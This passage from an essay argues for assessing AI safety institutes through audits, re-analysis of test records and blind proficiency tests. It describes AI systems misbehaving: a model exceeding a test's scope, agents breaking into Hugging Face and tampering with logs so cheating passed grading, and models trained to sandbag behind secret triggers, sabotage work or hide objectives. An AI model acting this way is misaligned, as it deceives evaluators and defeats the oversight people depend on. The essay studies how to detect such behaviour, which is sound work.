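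If secure running were scored only as part of test design, a strength elsewhere could hide a failure like this. The British institute had a sensible reason for leaving internet access open, since it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do with the model. After the alert, it stopped every run within an hour, contacted those affected, published an account and started checking past tests for similar behaviour. It plans an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. On this evidence, the institute would score poorly for secure running and well for following up incidents, and averaging the two scores would hide both results.

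An assessor who only read the institute's documents before July might have missed the weakness. The institute had guidelines on isolating tests, kept its test machines separate from its other systems and used tighter network controls in all its other evaluations. The assessor would have had to ask about this particular exercise or watch it. WHO already sends assessors to watch some medicines inspectors at work, and assessors of AI institutes could likewise sit in on a live test. They could also run a drill in which a harmless program tries to contact an address the assessors control, and time how long staff take to notice.

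Poor test design can make a test less secure. In some of the British runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to conclude, wrongly, that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. The institute thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but some models broke them even when they had all the information they needed.

### Rereading an evaluation with its raw records

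As part of WHO's second step, experts read some of a regulator's reviews. The closest equivalent for an AI institute would be to give experts one of its evaluations with the raw records, including the test code, the settings, the grades and the transcripts of everything the model did.

Raw records can reveal mistakes that a final score hides. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used a language model to search the logs of its own tests and found that leaked data had made one set-up's results invalid, so it excluded that set-up. An expert who had seen only the scores would probably have accepted them.

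The difficulty is the volume of material. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic first used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts for incidents and missed one. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. A visiting expert could read only a tiny fraction of such an archive and would have to rely on software to choose which transcripts to read.

An investigation at OpenAI illustrates the work involved. In July, agents the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to understand what the agents had done (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI redacted parts of their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Greenblatt's (2026)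 summary adds that the agents had tried to tamper with logs to make the scoring software accept cheating. Assessors therefore have to check that records are reliable before relying on them.

An assessor could learn a good deal about test design, grading and honest reporting from rereading, but less about whether the testers had drawn out everything the model could do. If a model can write working attack software but never does so during the tests, its transcripts will look the same as those of a model that can't.

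### Repeating an evaluation without settled methods

A second institute could repeat the evaluation without seeing how the first did it. This can expose simple errors, as it did in the first joint test. But two competent institutes can disagree because they set up the evaluation differently.

A model's test results depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs it step by step. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models on 15 customer-service tasks, using four scaffolds. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 on one scaffold, tied with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on another, and came last on a third. With only 15 tasks and one attempt at each, chance may explain some of these changes in ranking.

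A much larger analysis, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), used 30,859 test runs and also found that changing the scaffold can change an evaluation's conclusions. Running more tasks did not always help. For the same number of tasks, the estimated reliability of a ranking was about 0.44 if all the tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 if they came from nine. An institute that ran thousands of very similar tasks could therefore produce a precise score that still gave a government little information about how the model would do elsewhere.

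Testers also often fall short of the best available set-up. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor of 4,766 papers that evaluated language models. On an index of AI capability, the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier at the time of the evaluation. Some models may also do better with the scaffold their developers used in training. To guard against this, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) used a simple, purpose-built scaffold that none of the tested models could have been trained on.

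Critics could reasonably object that AI testing methods are still too unsettled for anyone to grade the testers. WHO judges medicines regulators against international standards and guidelines, including those of the ICH, and its *Manual for the performance evaluation of regulatory authorities* is 272 pages long. The institutes' network completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators only in July 2026. An assessor who marked an institute down for using an unusual scaffold might be penalising it for being ahead of the others.

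This is a good argument against requiring particular methods, but an assessor could still ask how the institute handles the uncertainty. Good testers would try more than one scaffold, repeat their runs and explain which conclusions still hold when the set-up changes. The objection is also weak against a test with a known answer, because the organiser can let the institute choose its method and mark only the result.

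### Models with a known hidden trait

In a proficiency test of an AI institute, the organiser could train a hidden trait into a model and ask the institute to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to favour answers it had learned automated graders rate highly, even when users would not want them, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

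The second group had only one team, so the experiment cannot prove that access made the difference, but it probably did. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that when Anthropic later built an AI agent to attempt the same task, the tools that mattered most were one for examining the model's internal workings and one for searching its training data. An institute could therefore pass a proficiency test with full access and still miss the same trait in its normal work, where a company may let it do little more than send messages to the model. The organiser should give each institute the access it usually gets.

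The British institute has taken part in a harder exercise. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether the institute's staff could detect "sandbagging", which is when a model does worse on a test than it can. One team prepared five models. Two had learned to do badly unless their input contained a secret signal, and the other three were harmless. Some also had odd habits meant to mislead the testers, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

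A second team, from the institute, had 160 person-hours to study the models but was not allowed to train them. It classified only one of the five correctly, a sandbagging model, and suspected all three harmless ones. It was confident that "the only model that should be deployed" was Cedar, which was also sandbagging. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time it caught Cedar and cleared one of the harmless models, but it no longer suspected the other sandbagger, so it classified two of the five correctly. It had run out of time for a training run that would probably have exposed that sandbagger.

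For another blind exercise, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three of five models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An automated auditing agent tested each model and wrote a report on it, but its reports and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. An Anthropic researcher identified the other two by reading the transcripts that the agent had rated most worrying, and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

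These results don't show that Anthropic's auditor is better than the British testers, because the two examined different models. The sabotaging models given to Anthropic's auditor had no training in hiding what they did, whereas the sandbagging models in the British test had learned to imitate the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. To compare institutes, an organiser would have to give them all the same models.

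The organiser could also make the test much easier or harder by changing how it trained the models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator found the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool. With that tool, it succeeded 86.6% of the time on one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It did much worse on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and the tool hardly helped when those models had also received the strongest training against confessing. A fair test would need several kinds of model, or institutes might prepare for only one.

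Automated investigators could help an organiser set the test's difficulty, because they can repeat a task without remembering the answer, which people can't. Anthropic's agent solved the task from Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the company ran many copies and combined their findings. If a freely available agent finds a trait in most of its attempts, an institute that misses that trait adds little.

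### How many models a fair test would need

The exercises with people used five models each, which is too few to grade an institute reliably. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at most one of the five right 19% of the time, so the British team's first result is not clear evidence that it did worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their exercise offers no statistical guarantees.

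Suppose that a good institute classifies 90% of models correctly and a mediocre one 60%, and that each model is equally hard.

| Test | Good institute passes | Mediocre institute passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 models, all correct | 59% | 8% |
| 5 models, at least 4 correct | 92% | 34% |
| 20 models, at least 16 correct | 96% | 5% |

With five models, the organiser must either fail many good institutes or pass many mediocre ones. A test with 20 models distinguishes good institutes from mediocre ones well. The British team spent 240 person-hours on its five models, so 20 would take about 960 hours at the same pace, or roughly half a year's work for one person. That is a lot for a small institute, although Singapore's medicines regulator spent more than ten times as long preparing for WHO's assessment.

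The test should include plenty of harmless models. Otherwise an institute could catch every harmful model by flagging them all, and governments that relied on it would waste time on false alarms. The organiser also has to make new models for each test, because institutes can practise on any that are public, including the 56 from *AuditBench*.

The British exercise also suggests a way to test whether an institute can draw out a model's full ability. Its organisers could measure each sandbagging model's true score by using the secret signal. An organiser could give an institute such a model, ask for its true score and compare the answer with the measured one. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on a single correct example of a task restored its full performance on that task every time. An institute that did not do this would report too low a score.

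A pass would be good evidence that an institute's testers can find the kind of problem the organiser planted, but weaker evidence that they can find problems in real models. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a deliberately installed lock may be easier to unlock than one that hides its ability for reasons of its own. An institute that knows it is being examined may also assign its best people and give them more time than usual. Assessors would therefore still need to reread some of the institute's ordinary evaluations, and to choose those evaluations themselves.

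### How long a listing could stay valid

A first listing of five years, like WHO's, would be far too long for an AI institute. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% of the British institute's expert-level hacking tasks on average, and its successor GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%. After another one or two improvements of that size, nearly every leading model would pass the tasks, and the institute could no longer use them to tell which was the most dangerous.

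The July incident is an even better argument for a short term. The institute's precautions had seemed adequate for earlier models but became inadequate when more capable ones arrived, even though the institute had not become any less careful or skilled. An assessor who approved its security a year earlier might have been right at the time.

Repeating the whole assessment every year would cost too much, but some parts go out of date more slowly than others. An institute's legal position and conflict-of-interest rules change slowly, so assessors could check them every three years. They could repeat the proficiency test every year. These periods are guesses and may prove too long.

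Listing institutes by risk area, such as hacking or biological weapons, would help to limit the work. If an institute sought listings in three areas and each needed a test with 20 models, its staff would spend about 2,900 hours a year on the tests. The organiser would have to be careful with the most dangerous subjects, since nobody should train a model to design weapons just to test an institute. It could instead hide knowledge of an obscure but harmless branch of chemistry in a model.

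Some events should lead to a new check before a listing expires. WHO uses its own judgment to decide whether a change, such as the FDA's loss of staff, requires one. An AI scheme could name the triggers in advance, such as a serious incident, the departure of most of a specialist team, or new models with capabilities the institute has never tested. It could also set a deadline for the assessor to publish its decision. Under such a rule, the British incident would have led to a new check of secure running, but the institute's listing for reporting would have stayed in force.

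### Developers' control over access

UK AISI reports that it tested early versions of two Claude models for sabotage in a collaboration with Anthropic. An institute that depends on such collaborations has a reason to soften its findings, because a company that dislikes them can withhold its next model. Assessors could check for this by comparing draft reports with the published versions and asking who requested each change.

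The assessors would need their own access. After the Hugging Face incident, METR set out what an independent investigation should establish, including which safeguards were active and whether the agents tried to deceive people. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, but any extension requires the company's consent. Outsiders can evidently get access, but so far only on terms the company has agreed to.

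Secrecy need not prevent a test. Assessors could read confidential files at the institute's own offices, as WHO's experts did in Singapore. They could also publish a statement about what others had removed from their report, as the Hugging Face investigators did. Outsiders can also compare separate accounts of the same event. OpenAI published its own description of what its model did in the British incident, so readers need not rely only on the institute's version.

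Proficiency tests avoid most of these difficulties. The organiser can start from open-weight models, as Taylor and colleagues did, so no company has to give permission or reveal secrets. Afterwards it can publish the models, the answers and each institute's score, so that outsiders can check the marking. But a developer could still refuse to give its next model to an institute that did very well, or give the institute only a few days to test it. A state would therefore have to check, for each report it relied on, what the testers could examine and for how long.
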